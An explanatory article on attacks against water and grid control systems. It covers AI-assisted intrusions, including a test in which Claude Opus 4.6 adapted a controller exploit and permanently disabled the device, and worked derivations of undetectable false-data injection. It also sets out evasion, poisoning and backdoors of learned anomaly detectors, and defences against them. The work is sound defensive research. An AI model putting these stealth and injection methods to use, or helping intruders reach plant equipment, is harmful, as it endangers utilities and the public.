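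The agencies think the attackers are probably studying their targets and preparing for later disruption. The advisory reports no physical damage and does not name the group. The agencies say that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to develop such scripts, but they give no figure for the reduction and do not explain how they know that AI wrote them. They may have good reasons to withhold this. Their main advice is to take controllers off the internet, install security updates and strengthen access controls, and it would be much the same if people had written the scripts without AI.

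### Why physical damage has been rare

Attackers have not wrecked more equipment, even though so many controllers are open to the internet. A common explanation is that they lack process knowledge, an understanding of what a plant does and what would damage it. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* makes this argument using security company Kaspersky's review of about forty industrial incidents. Sending a command to an exposed controller has been easy for years, but knowing which command would break something requires engineering knowledge that usually takes years to learn.

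In the invented town, an intruder who gets into the PLC can change a stored number in seconds. But to flood the street, the intruder has to know which number sets the level where the pump stops, that the tank overflows at 5.0 m, and that filling it from 4.0 m takes at least 33 minutes, during which somebody may notice. A separate high-level switch would prevent the flood, and the PLC's memory might contain no sign of it.

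Help Net Security contrasts two attacks on Israeli targets. At a food producer, an intruder who evidently understood refrigeration opened valves so that liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. ZionSiphon, malware aimed at water treatment and desalination plants, was much less competently written. An error in its target check made it delete itself, and the function meant to raise chlorine levels only added text to a file.

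The food plant is good evidence for the argument, but ZionSiphon is weaker evidence than it looks. Its developers knew that too much chlorine would be harmful. They failed because they couldn't write working software for industrial equipment, and language models are much better placed to supply that skill than the skill of running a water plant.

Attackers can also do some damage with very little process knowledge. In October 2026, attackers disrupted refrigeration at more than 700 French supermarkets, according to the Vietnamese news site Báo Mới. They lengthened the defrosting cycle from one hour to eight, a setting that a store manager could change. Hundreds of shops used similar controllers, so the attackers could learn one setting and use it everywhere. Large amounts of food spoiled, and the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI recorded at least 15 fires. Its director blamed weak passwords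 and equipment connected directly to the internet. The same campaign also reached equipment at some small hydroelectric sites.

The need for process knowledge is probably one of several reasons why damage has been rare. WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* notes that most utilities in the July attacks kept working by switching to manual procedures. Braham's water tower gave its staff two days to fix the problem. AI can supply process knowledge, but it cannot make a full tower drain faster than the pipes allow. Some attackers may also be holding back. If the agencies are right about the Siemens activity, that group is saving its access for later.

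### Whether AI now supplies the missing knowledge

Help Net Security overstates the case when it takes Monterrey as a sign that the gap is closing. It argues that a model that recognises an industrial gateway and explains why it matters provides "exactly the ingredient" that attackers have lacked. Claude did help the attacker by explaining what a server was for, which the attacker apparently didn't know. But damaging the pumps takes much more knowledge than recognising the gateway that leads to them, and the attacker never got far enough to need it.

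A controlled test that the security company Forescout reported on 1 September 2026 gives better evidence about controllers. Researchers used Claude to adapt a working attack on one WAGO controller to a similar model. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they first tried Claude Sonnet 4.6, which crashed the second controller but struggled to run code on it. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded with researchers steering it away from false leads, and the whole effort took eight hours. Once Opus had solved the main problem, it produced two working versions of the attack in 12 minutes. It then permanently disabled the controller while trying to improve them.

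Going by the title of Security Affairs' *$536 and 8 Hours*, the experiment cost $536, which almost any attacker could afford. The need for expert guidance is a more serious limit, although Opus 4.6 is not the strongest model that researchers have tested on such tasks. The experiment measured how well a model can break into a controller, so it provides little evidence about process knowledge, and the attackers in July had already reached controllers without having to break into anything. The ruined controller is still a warning that an attacker who understands neither the device nor the plant could cause damage by accident.

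AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tests whether models can carry out a complete attack on a simulated network. One test, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In April 2026 an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete it, though AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking operational technology. A newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, becoming the first model to do so.

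That is fast progress, but with only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. AISI describes its test networks as small and undefended, and the model starts with access to them. In a real plant, it would also face operators who can close a valve by hand and equipment that behaves in ways no simulation has captured. The result shows that a model can sometimes complete a chain of steps that includes industrial control, but not whether it could work out what would harm a particular plant.

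The evidence is strongest that AI helps attackers find industrial equipment and write software for it. Security specialists whom Sabin interviewed agree, and one notes that attackers once had to obtain a device or study its manuals before they could target it. There is no public case yet in which a model supplied the engineering knowledge behind physical damage. It would be unwise to rely on this for long, because much of that knowledge is in textbooks and manuals, which language models handle well, and an attacker who has copied a utility's historian could ask a model to explain the rest.

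### Attacks on a utility's own AI

None of the published reports on these incidents describes an attack through a utility's own machine-learning component. There appears to be no confirmed case of an intruder poisoning a utility's training data, deliberately deceiving its anomaly detector or hijacking its language-model assistant. The flaw in Rockwell's machine-learning product comes closest, but CISA knew of no one who had exploited it.

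The lack of recorded attacks on learned components is weak evidence that they are secure. Few small utilities have a learned component worth attacking, and intruders have had little reason to look for one while default passwords still work. Investigators could also miss such an attack, because a detector that somebody has tampered with may look like one that has drifted. They may also not publish what they find. Maple Plain, one of the Minnesota cities, withheld details of its incident because releasing them might put infrastructure at risk.

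The absence of reported attacks on utilities' models is hardly any evidence that the models would withstand one, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose attackers break into 100 utilities, 5% of which have a learned component in the control room. If the attackers interfere with the component in one case out of ten, and investigators recognise and report half of those cases, the expected number of reports is 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.25, and the chance of seeing none is about 78%. If half of the utilities had such components and attackers interfered with half of those, the same reporting rate would produce about twelve expected reports, and finding none would be surprising. The absence of reports is therefore good evidence that attacks on utilities' models are not already both common and easy to spot.

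Attackers may also mislead a model without knowing it is there. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) summarises research by Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 found that CyberAv3ngers had moved on from posting slogans on operators' screens to rewriting control logic and faking the values that operators see. A detector that draws on the same falsified data would be misled along with the operator. So far, researchers have measured how well detectors cope with false readings only on testbeds.

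## False readings fed to a running model

Sensors stick and drift even without an attack, so control rooms have long checked readings against one another. Software uses some instruments to estimate what another should read, and the difference between the actual and estimated readings is called the residual. Ordinary meter error produces small residuals, while a large one means something is wrong with an instrument, the plant or the data. An attacker who fakes a reading therefore has to keep the residual small to avoid detection.

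Suppose the invented town's tank has a level sensor and flow meters on its inlet and outlet. In one minute, 9 m³ flows in and 3 m³ flows out, so the tank gains 6 m³ and its level rises by 0.03 m. A mass balance is the rule that the change in stored water equals water in minus water out. An attacker who wants the tank to overflow unnoticed forges a constant level reading. The flow meters now imply a gain of 6 m³, while the level sensor implies no gain. The difference, called the residual, is far larger than ordinary meter error, so the detector raises an alarm.

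The attacker can prevent the alarm by forging a second reading. If the outlet meter also reports 9 m³ instead of 3 m³, outflow appears to equal inflow, which matches the steady level reading. The residual is then zero even though the tank is still filling.

### The same lie on a power grid

Power companies run this check on a much larger scale. A control centre can't measure everything it needs to know about a grid, so it collects readings from many meters and computes the voltages that fit them best. Other programs use the result of this calculation, called state estimation, to decide, for example, whether a generator should produce more. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, identified a family of false readings that always pass the check.

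They used a simplified, linear description of the grid:

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m meter readings and e is the list of their errors. The n unknowns in x are voltage angles, which measure how far the alternating voltage in one place runs ahead of or behind the voltage elsewhere. H is a table with m rows and n columns that gives the reading each meter would show for any set of angles. H depends on the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. A check is possible because there are more meters than unknowns.

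The software computes the best-fitting estimate, x̂, by weighted least squares:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

W gives accurate meters more weight. The residual is r = z − Hx̂, and the software raises an alarm if the length of r exceeds a threshold. When meter errors are normally distributed, engineers can set the threshold to give a chosen false alarm rate, such as 5%.

Now suppose an attacker adds a list of false amounts, a, to the readings. For most choices of a, the residual grows. But if the attacker picks any list of errors c and sets a = Hc, the estimate shifts by exactly c, and the new residual is

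(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂ = r

The residual is unchanged, so the false readings pass if the unaltered ones would have. The derivation does not limit the size of c.

In the same notation, the tank's two unknowns are the volumes that flow in and out each minute, and its three readings are the inlet meter, the outlet meter and the change in stored volume. The rows of H are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). An attacker who adds 6 to the outlet reading and subtracts 6 from the change in stored volume produces a = (0, 6, −6), which equals Hc for c = (0, 6). Subtracting 6 from the change in stored volume alone gives a = (0, 0, −6). No c produces this a, because both parts of c must be zero when the two flow readings are unaltered.

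A better model of the tank would not solve this, because the forged readings are exactly those the instruments would give if the town really were drawing 9 m³ a minute. A program that receives only these three numbers has to give both cases the same score, whether an engineer wrote it or a computer fitted it to data. More information can separate the cases. For example, a detector that has learned the town's daily pattern of water use might flag a draw of 9 m³ a minute at three in the morning, but an attacker who knows the pattern can wait until breakfast time, when such a draw is normal.

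### How many meters the attacker needs

Liu and colleagues proved that control of any m − n + 1 meters is always enough for an attack of this kind. For the tank, that is 3 − 2 + 1, or any two of the three instruments. Their largest example was a standard model grid with 1,122 meters and 300 buses (the points where lines meet). One bus serves as the reference, which leaves 299 unknown angles, so the guarantee requires control of 824 meters, which is hardly practical for an attacker.

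An attacker who can choose which meters to compromise needs far fewer of them. In the simulated grids, four were enough to introduce some undetected error. Four are enough at a bus at the end of a single line because a false angle there affects only the meter at each end of the line and the meters for power entering the grid at the two buses. Injecting a specific error into one chosen angle of the 300-bus grid took ten meters in most cases. Access to randomly picked meters was much less useful. With 30% of the meters, the attacker could construct an undetected error about 60% of the time on the 300-bus grid and about 10% of the time on a 118-bus grid.

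These results come from simulation and assume an attacker who knows H and can alter readings before the control centre uses them, both of which are hard to achieve. Power companies usually keep H secret, although Liu and colleagues point out that parts of a grid's layout are public. Their study also used only the linear model, while real grids obey nonlinear equations.

More recent work weakens the last two of these reservations. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, describe the full nonlinear equations geometrically. Sets of readings that obey the physics form a curved surface inside the much larger space of conceivable readings. The residual measures how far a set of readings lies from that surface, so false readings that stay on the surface do not increase it.

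The simulated attacker did not know the properties of the grid's lines. It used past readings and the general power-flow equations found in textbooks to train a neural network, which learned what combinations of readings were physically consistent. On six simulated grids with 14 to 200 buses, the false readings passed the standard test at least as often as honest readings were expected to. When the test was set to reject 5% of honest data, at least 95% of the false data passed. Without the textbook equations, the network's false readings were less physically consistent, and the test caught more of them.

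Xiao and Weng also tried an autoencoder, a learned detector, and false readings passed it more often than they passed the standard test. The researchers attribute this to the autoencoder's reliance on patterns in the data, whereas the standard test uses the actual equations of the grid. They did not test detectors that look at how readings change over time, so their results apply only to checks on one set of readings at a time. Still, the experiment suggests that an attacker who has copied a utility's historian could get false readings past these checks without the utility's engineering drawings.

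### Which sensors to trust

It follows from the algebra that operators can defend against this attack by protecting some readings from tampering. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* shows that protecting a set of basic measurements is both necessary and sufficient to detect the attack that Liu and colleagues described. In the tank, protecting any two of the three instruments is enough, because together they determine what the third should show, so any false reading from the third produces a residual.

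Adding a second level sensor also helps, because an attacker who wants to hide the filling then has to forge both level sensors and a flow meter. This works only if the sensors are independent. If both level readings travel through the same PLC, an intruder who controls it can forge them together, so the second sensor protects against a broken instrument but not against this attacker. For a utility worried about forged data, a second sensor on its own cable is probably a better purchase than a more sophisticated detector.

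### What changes when the detector is learned

An engineer can write down and defend a mass balance rule. A learned detector is instead fitted to past data on which readings occur together, and it may classify as normal some combinations that could never happen in the plant. This gives an attacker another way past it, called evasion, which means changing the inputs so that the model classifies them as "normal" instead of "attack". An attacker with a copy of the model can largely calculate the change needed, since the model's formula shows which inputs affect its score most.

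Evasion differs from two other ways to defeat a detector, although one attack can combine them. False-data injection, in the sense used by Liu and colleagues, exploits the plant's physics and works even against a detector with a perfect model of the plant. A replay attack sends the control room genuine readings from an earlier time. These readings are consistent and normal because they were once true, but they do not change when an operator closes a valve.

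Much of the research on evasion uses the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT) at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, a small working plant that produces about five gallons of treated water a minute. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, 2025) describes six stages, from a raw-water tank through filtration and reverse osmosis to distribution, with 51 sensors and actuators (pumps and valves). To create a public dataset, researchers ran the plant normally for seven days, then for four more days with 36 attacks. Some attacks aimed to overflow or empty a tank, and others to burst a pipe or stop the filters.

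Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Beyond the Image Domain*, used data from SWaT's first stage, which has a tank, an inlet valve, two pumps, a flow sensor and a level sensor. They trained a neural network on normal operation to predict the next flow and level readings. Instead of judging each prediction error on its own, their detector added the errors up:

S(now) = S(before) + max(0, r − μ − σ)

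Here r is the latest residual, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the residuals in training. Only the part of the residual above μ + σ adds to the sum S, and the detector raises an alarm when S passes a threshold. A second sum does the same for residuals in the other direction.

In the invented town, suppose μ is zero, σ is 0.005 m and the threshold is 0.03 m, with one reading a minute. If the attacker understates the rise in the tank by 0.008 m a minute, each reading adds 0.003 m to the sum, and the alarm sounds after ten minutes. If the attacker understates it by only 0.005 m a minute, the sum never grows. That hides an inflow of 1 m³ a minute, which takes 200 minutes to raise the tank from 4.0 m to the brim, compared with 33 minutes at the full rate. The detector does not prevent the overflow, but it gives the staff nearly three more hours to notice the problem. A check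 over longer periods would help, because after three hours the flow meters have recorded 180 m³ that the reported level does not show.

The detector built by Zizzo and colleagues caught all three undisguised attacks in their data: an overflow, a burst pipe and an emptied tank. They then disguised the overflow. Their attacker could falsify only the valve and pump positions sent to the detector, while the level and flow readings stayed true. The attacker chose false positions that made the network predict the rising level the sensors were reporting. Both running sums stayed below their thresholds until the attacker stopped, when the prediction error jumped.

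This very strong attacker had complete knowledge of the detector and of how the tank would respond. Zizzo and colleagues found that the knowledge of the tank was crucial. They worked on recordings, so no operator could step in, and they demonstrated one disguised attack without measuring a success rate. Since the level readings were true, an ordinary high-level alarm could still have sounded. Their result is a good reason to keep such alarms when installing a learned detector.

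### Attackers with less access or less knowledge

A more realistic attacker controls only some of the instruments. Erba and colleagues studied evasion under physical constraints in 2019. Anthi, Williams and colleagues report in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Cybersecurity Defences in Industrial Control Systems* (2020) that Erba's team demonstrated two types of real-time attack and used an autoencoder to generate the disguised readings. Mustafa and colleagues add that the method replaced readings with values from the sensor's normal range, which could change them by a large amount.

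False readings can still be detected even if each one is within its normal range. In the town, an inflow of 9 m³, an outflow of 3 m³ and a steady level are all ordinary, but they cannot occur together. An attacker who controls only the level sensor can hide no more than the detector's tolerance, which was 1 m³ a minute in the example above, but one who also controls the outlet meter can hide all 6 m³.

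Anthi and colleagues instead assumed an attacker who had their data but not their detector. The data came from a small power-grid testbed with two generators and four protective relays, and included 55,663 malicious records and 22,714 harmless ones. An attacker without the detector can train their own model, find disguises that deceive it, and try them on the real one. The disguises often work there too, because models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes.

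The most damaging disguise setting made a random forest, a detector that combines many decision trees, pass 9,732 of 22,362 attack records (44%) as harmless. Another setting made the attacks easier to recognise, and only 5% got through. An attacker who cannot test disguises against the real detector would not know which setting to use.

The detector was also poor to begin with. At the same settings, it raised false alarms on 6,149 of 8,989 harmless, unaltered records. Its F1 score, a combined measure of how many attacks a detector finds and how many of its alarms are real, fell from 0.67 to 0.57 under the worst disguise, although the paper reports a drop of 16 points. It is hard to say how much the disguise would have lowered a good detector's score.

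In *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence of how much an attacker's knowledge helps. They built a rig that mixes liquids from two reservoirs in a main tank, using industrial controllers and networking equipment. Their attacker delayed messages without changing the contents, so the controller acted on accurate but outdated readings and its commands arrived late. They used reinforcement learning to train a program to choose the delays, rewarding it for disturbing the process and for going unnoticed. After training it in simulation, they tested it on the rig against five neural-network detectors.

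| Attack | Share of attacks that the five detectors caught |
|---|---|
| Random delays | 84% to 99% |
| Learned delays, no knowledge of the detector | 69% to 70% |
| Learned delays, partial knowledge | 28% to 37% |
| Learned delays, full knowledge | 0.1% or less |

The second row makes the detectors look better than they were, because about half of their alarms were false. The table's figures are for the stealthier of two attack strategies. They are consistent, but some of the published figures for the more aggressive strategy contradict each other. The gap between the first and last rows suggests that vendors' tests can mislead, since a detector that catches 99% of clumsy attacks may catch almost none from somebody who has studied it. A utility therefore has good reason to keep its model file and settings secret. Secrecy helps less than the table might suggest, though, because even an attacker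 with no knowledge of the detector did noticeably better than random delays.

### Why a plant is harder to deceive than an image classifier

Most research on evasion concerns images, where an attacker can alter any pixel and the rest of the image does not change in response. Researchers usually require the alteration to be too small for a person to see. Zizzo and colleagues argue that this requirement means little in a plant and that other limits matter more.

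An attacker on an industrial network can reach only some of the channels, and the equipment rejects messages if certain parts are altered. The plant's state also keeps changing, so to hide a filling tank for 33 minutes, the town's attacker has to send 33 consecutive sets of readings that are consistent with each other, with the instruments outside the attacker's control and with what the tank did a minute earlier. An attacker who cannot predict how the tank will behave can only disguise the current reading and hope the next one can be disguised too. Timing also matters because a process is easier to upset at some moments than at others.

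Human operators are a less certain safeguard, though they might notice an obviously wrong level that the detector misses. Zizzo and colleagues note that events on a power grid can move too fast for anyone to react. At a water utility, where operators have only the screen to go by, a reading that is far from the true level may look as plausible as one that is slightly off.

These constraints make an attack harder but do not rule it out. They are also a reason for caution about some published results. The method that Anthi and colleagues used changes the inputs that most influence a classifier, but it does not check whether the altered voltages and currents could occur together in a real circuit. Some of the altered readings might therefore fail a simple physical test that the classifier did not include.

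### How a false reading becomes a wrong action

An attacker who wants to deceive a model that sets targets or operates equipment may not have to touch the plant's own sensors.

The town's demand forecaster illustrates this. Suppose the town uses 2,000 m³ of water on a typical summer day, and its demand forecast rises by 2% for each degree of forecast temperature. If someone lowers the temperatures in the weather feed by 5°C, predicted demand falls by 10%, or 200 m³. The pump schedule is then 200 m³ short, and the tank ends the day a metre lower than planned. Every tank reading is true, so the mass balance gives no warning.

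Averaging several models, as ERCOT does for its main forecast, gives little protection if they all receive the same false temperature. A second weather source would help more, and so would a limit in the PLC that starts the pump when the level is low, regardless of the schedule. Staff could also compare predicted and actual use during the day, and would see the error growing by lunchtime.

On the grid, false readings can spread in a similar way through state estimation. A false estimate goes to the programs that test whether the grid could survive the loss of a line or generator, and their results affect how operators run the power plants. Liu and colleagues warn that errors could grow along the way and cause a large blackout. Their simulations stop at the estimate, so this concern is plausible but untested.

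A controller reacts to a false reading at once, and its reaction changes what the sensors report next. Suppose the learned valve controller tries to hold the tank at 4.6 m and an attacker makes the level read 0.5 m too low. The controller keeps filling until the reading reaches 4.6 m, when the true level is 5.1 m and above the brim. An ordinary controller would make the same mistake, but a learned one may also respond sharply to a small change in an untested combination of inputs.

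Programs trained by reinforcement learning make a sequence of decisions, which attackers can exploit. Pasikhani and colleagues review several such attacks. In one, the attacker falsifies inputs only when the program scores one action far above the others, since a wrong choice is likely to do the most harm then. For the tank, a false reading at 4.5 m does far more damage than one at 2 m. In another, the attacker predicts where a series of actions will lead and steers the program step by step towards a harmful state. Both attacks need fewer false readings than constant interference, so a detector has fewer to find.

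Tests on the liquid-mixing rig measured the physical effect, though with an ordinary controller rather than a learned one. Over 100 runs, the stealthy delays pushed the process about 3% away from its set points, the values that the controller tries to hold. The aggressive strategy pushed it about 9% away and was easier to detect. A 3% error in a mixture could spoil a batch of medicine, but the same error in the level of a storage tank would probably not matter. Pasikhani and colleagues expect the method to work best on slow processes such as blending, dosing and filtration, where small delays are hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. In fast safety loops, even a delay of a few milliseconds may be noticeable.

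### Defences and attackers who know about them

The most studied defence is adversarial training, in which developers create disguised attacks and add them to the training data. In its original form, the model learns to reduce its average error across ordinary and disguised examples. Anthi and colleagues retrained their detectors with a fifth of the disguised records that had most reduced their performance. The random forest's F1 score rose to 0.76 and the single decision tree's to 0.80. But the new disguised records in the test were made with the same method as those in the training data, and Anthi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can anticipate every kind of disguise.

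Mustafa and colleagues report more impressive results on SWaT, but their accuracy figures mostly reflect the large share of normal records in the test data. They generated 112,480 disguised attack records, combined them with normal data, trained three detectors and reported an accuracy of up to 95%. Because 88% of the test records were normal, a program that never raised an alarm would score 88%. One of the three detectors did this and missed all 53,900 attack records. The best detector raised no false alarms but missed 37% of the attack records. Each record covers one second, so it may have caught part of most attacks, but the published tables do not show how many of the 36 attacks it detected.

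The test was also easier than it sounds. Mustafa and colleagues say the detectors never trained on the attack data, but the researchers made the disguised records by altering those data. Retraining therefore exposed the detectors to records similar to those in the test. The paper's tables include no test against a new attacker who knew about the retraining.

The training in the *Baiting AI* study was more realistic because attacker and detector took turns improving. After 100 rounds, the detectors' F1 scores against the aggressive attacker with no inside knowledge had risen by 9% to 14% from about 0.59, so even the best stayed below 0.73. Against random delays, the same kinds of detector had scored between 0.83 and 0.995. On this evidence, adversarial training is worthwhile, but it recovers only part of the detection performance lost to a capable attacker.

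Some developers add a separate filter that looks for disguised inputs. Zizzo and colleagues warn that researchers have repeatedly proposed such filters and later found them weak. They recommend testing any defence against attacks designed to evade it.

Physical invariants are rules that must hold whatever the model has learned, such as the mass balance or a limit on how fast a tank can fill. Pasikhani and colleagues recommend putting simple invariants into the PLC as lightweight checks, although they left invariant-based detectors out of their experiments. Unlike a learned boundary, an invariant has no accidental gaps that an attacker can exploit with odd combinations of inputs. The attacker has to satisfy the rule, and the algebra shows what that requires. An attacker who knows the rule can satisfy it by forging both the town's level sensor and a flow meter, but not by forging the level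 sensor alone.

Other defences try to be hard for the attacker to predict. Obata, Kobayashi and Yamashita (2022), in *Sensor Scheduling-Based Detection of False Data Injection Attacks*, propose choosing at random which sensors to use in each estimate. Suppose the town has two level sensors, and the attacker is forging the readings from one of them and from the outlet meter. A program that picks one level sensor at random each minute has a 50% chance of picking the sensor with true readings. The chance that it misses the attack for five minutes, by picking the forged sensor every time, is about 3%.

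A program that used both level sensors every minute would catch this false reading immediately, so random selection is most useful where an estimate cannot include every sensor. It does not help when the false amounts equal Hc for all the sensors, because they are then consistent for any selection, and the attacker does not need to know which sensors the program will pick.

A hidden check can catch replayed readings in a similar way. The PLC could close the inlet valve slightly at unpredictable moments, and the software could then look for the small drop in flow that should follow. Replayed readings would not show this drop. An attacker who can both see the command and forge the reading can add the expected drop, so the check works only if the command stays secret. Moving the valve more often also wears it out sooner, and the town would have to weigh that against the chance of such an attack.

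## Corrupted training data and tampered models

An attacker can try to get forged readings past a trained detector, or can change the detector beforehand so that it accepts readings it would otherwise have flagged. Poisoning does the latter by corrupting the data from which a model learns. In the invented town, an intruder could add records to the historian that show water pouring into the tank while the level stays flat. A detector trained on those records would treat the combination as normal and raise no alarm when somebody later froze the level reading to hide an overflow.

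Training data can also be corrupted by accident, which engineers call contamination. If a level sensor sticks for a week and nobody marks the readings as faulty, the detector learns from them just as it would from forged ones. But an attacker chooses records that will hide a particular attack, so a model that copes with accidental errors may still fail against deliberate ones.

Some poisoning creates a backdoor, which changes the model's output only when a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its input. The town's detector might work properly for years but raise no alarm after the inlet valve has closed and reopened twice within a minute. *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jean and Kuniyilh, 2026) tested backdoors in models that find faults in electrical equipment, and reports success with 10% of the training data poisoned, a large share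 equal to more than five weeks of a year's records. *Blind Concealment from Reconstruction-based Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Walita, Erba and colleagues) tested five backdoor designs on autoencoders, using a public collection of attacks on a water network, and four of the designs worked.

An attacker who can write to the computer that runs the model can replace the model file or change the alarm threshold, which is easier than corrupting the training data. Checking the training records would not reveal this tampering, because they stay intact.

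### How bad records reach a model

Many plant anomaly detectors train only on data from normal operation, so someone must first remove the abnormal periods. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) describes how abnormal data can stay in the training set. Staff may never have labelled an attack, or may have labelled the wrong hours. If the historian records universal time and the incident log uses local time, an engineer who deletes "two to four in the afternoon" can remove two hours of normal data and leave the whole incident in. Merging exports can also restore a deleted incident if another copy of the data still contains it.

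An intruder with access to the historian can change stored training data without affecting the running plant. The PLC still acts on true readings and the number of records stays the same, so operators see nothing unusual. If the model retrains automatically, an attacker doesn't need access to the historian, because forged sensor readings end up in the training data anyway.

Models that learn from labelled examples of attacks can also be attacked through their labels. In *Adversarial Attacks on Supervised Energy-Based Anomaly Detection in Clean Water Systems*, Moradpoor, Abah and colleagues (2025) switched labels between "attack" and "harmless" in data from a simulated chlorination process. They also tried two ways of disguising inputs. Accuracy fell significantly, by amounts that varied with the algorithm and the attack.

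### Eleven detectors with contaminated training data

Ozbek and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, published in August 2026. They used 449,919 records from the SWaT water-treatment testbed, each with 44 sensor and actuator values, and 12% of the records came from attacks. They trained eleven detectors on normal records that they had contaminated in three ways:

- Random injection added attack records, picked at random, as if they were normal.
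- Targeted injection added the attack records closest to the average normal record.
- Feature noise added small random errors to some of the normal records.

The contamination was equal to 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the size of the clean training set. Three repetitions of each combination gave 396 contaminated runs. The researchers then set the alarm thresholds on clean, labelled data and measured each detector's performance on clean test data.

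The F1 scores in the table reflect both missed attacks and false alarms. The last column is the clean score minus the largest reported drop.

| Detector | How it judges a reading | F1, clean training | Attack records missed, clean training | Lowest F1 after contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM-AE | Error in rebuilding 30 consecutive records | 0.88 | 20% | 0.44 |
| LOF | How crowded its neighbourhood of training records is | 0.88 | 14% | 0.22 |
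| ABOD | Angles to nearby training records | 0.87 | 20% | 0.20 |
| Autoencoder | Error in rebuilding one record | 0.87 | 20% | 0.57 |
| KNN | Distance to the fifth-nearest training record | 0.85 | 23% | 0.20 |
| One-class SVM | Position relative to a boundary around the training data | 0.81 | 29% | 0.75 |
| PCA | Error in rebuilding it from a few linear patterns | 0.81 | 31% | 0.77 |
| HBOS | How rare each sensor's value is | 0.77 | 34% | 0.76 |
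| CBLOF | Distance to clusters of training records | 0.75 | 39% | 0.57 |
| Isolation forest | How easily random cuts separate it from the rest | 0.73 | 42% | 0.73 |
| MCD | Distance from a centre that ignores outliers | 0.73 | 32% | 0.60 |

The highest clean scores mostly fell furthest. Random injection at 1% cut ABOD from 0.87 to about 0.31, KNN from 0.85 to 0.34, LOF from 0.88 to 0.40 and LSTM-AE from 0.88 to 0.44. ABOD, KNN and LOF each missed more than about 70% of attack records in at least one setting. At their lowest scores, these three detectors were useless, since raising an alarm on every record would score about 0.22.

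The tank example illustrates a possible reason. Suppose 1% of the town's training records show a steady level when it should have risen by 0.03 m. A detector that compares a frozen reading with the nearest past records finds several exact matches and gives it an anomaly score of zero. A detector that uses the average of all the records hardly changes, because the bad records shift that average by only 0.0003 m.

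PCA, the one-class SVM, HBOS and the isolation forest all stayed within 0.07 of the scores they got with clean training data. This stability is of limited value, because they missed 29% to 42% of attack records even when the training data was clean. Going by F1 alone and taking the worst cases, ABOD is a better choice than PCA only if the chance of contamination is below about 10%, and few utilities could be that sure a year of historian data is clean. PCA also trained in 1.5 seconds, compared with 250 for ABOD.

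Targeted injection was often less harmful than random injection at low doses, but ABOD, KNN and LOF failed as the dose rose. Feature noise did little damage, but its typical size was only 15% of each sensor's ordinary variation, so the result is not evidence about the effect of large or coordinated errors.

All of these results come from one testbed, and none of the contamination was designed to defeat a particular detector. The lack of targeted contamination matters most for PCA, which looks like the safest choice in the table. Ozbek and colleagues cite earlier work by Rubinstein and colleagues showing that deliberate poisoning can distort anomaly detectors, especially those based on PCA.

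Setting thresholds and testing on clean data probably also makes the detectors look better than they are. In a real utility, a mislabelled incident could end up in the training, threshold and test data. The detector would raise no alarm during the incident, and the test would count that as correct. The two neural networks had a further advantage because the researchers chose their settings partly by how well they withstood targeted injection.

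Other features of the benchmark may exaggerate the damage. The researchers split the records at random for every model except LSTM-AE, so an injected record could be one second away from a test record of the same attack. A detector that has learned to accept one attack will not necessarily accept a different one. The doses were also large. One percent of a year is more than three and a half days, while a 33-minute overflow is less than 0.01% of a year. The benchmark did not test doses that small.

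### Detectors that retrain while running

The benchmark covers models that engineers train once from stored records, but a detector that retrains automatically is open to a slower attack. Suppose the town's detector compares the rise in level with the flow meters, and accepts a shortfall up to 0.01 m a minute larger than any in its training data. The training data contain no shortfall at first, so the limit is 0.01 m a minute. An attacker can understate the rise by 0.01 m a minute without raising an alarm, and the false records enter the next month's training data. This raises the limit to 0.02 m a minute. After another month it is 0.03 m a minute, and the attacker can freeze the level reading while the tank fills at its full rate. Accurate readings still pass, so nobody has a reason to suspect the detector.

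Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, tested poisoning on an autoencoder-based detector. Their attacker could falsify one sensor and had full knowledge of the detector, but could not reach the network between the PLC and the control room. The detector retrained only on data that had raised no alarm, so the attacker had to poison it gradually. The researchers took seven SWaT attacks that falsify the water level in a tank and recreated them in recordings of normal operation.

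Kravchik and colleagues' simpler method hid all seven attacks from a detector that examined two records at a time, using between 1 and 11 batches of false readings. It hid six from a detector that examined 30 at a time, using 5 to 39 batches. They note that there was often more false data than original training data. An attack this long gives staff more chances to notice it, and ordinary changes in the plant may undo its effect.

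Halving the detector's alarm threshold stopped many of the attacks on which the researchers tried it. On SWaT, they could have cut the threshold to a quarter of its default without causing false alarms, so the default gave the attacker unnecessary leeway.

Earlier the same year, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, reached the opposite conclusion using the same two kinds of poisoning algorithm and the same testbed. Their autoencoder withstood poisoning for all ten relevant SWaT attacks. These conflicting results are weak evidence that retrained detectors in general are either safe or broken, so a utility would have to test its own detector with its own settings.

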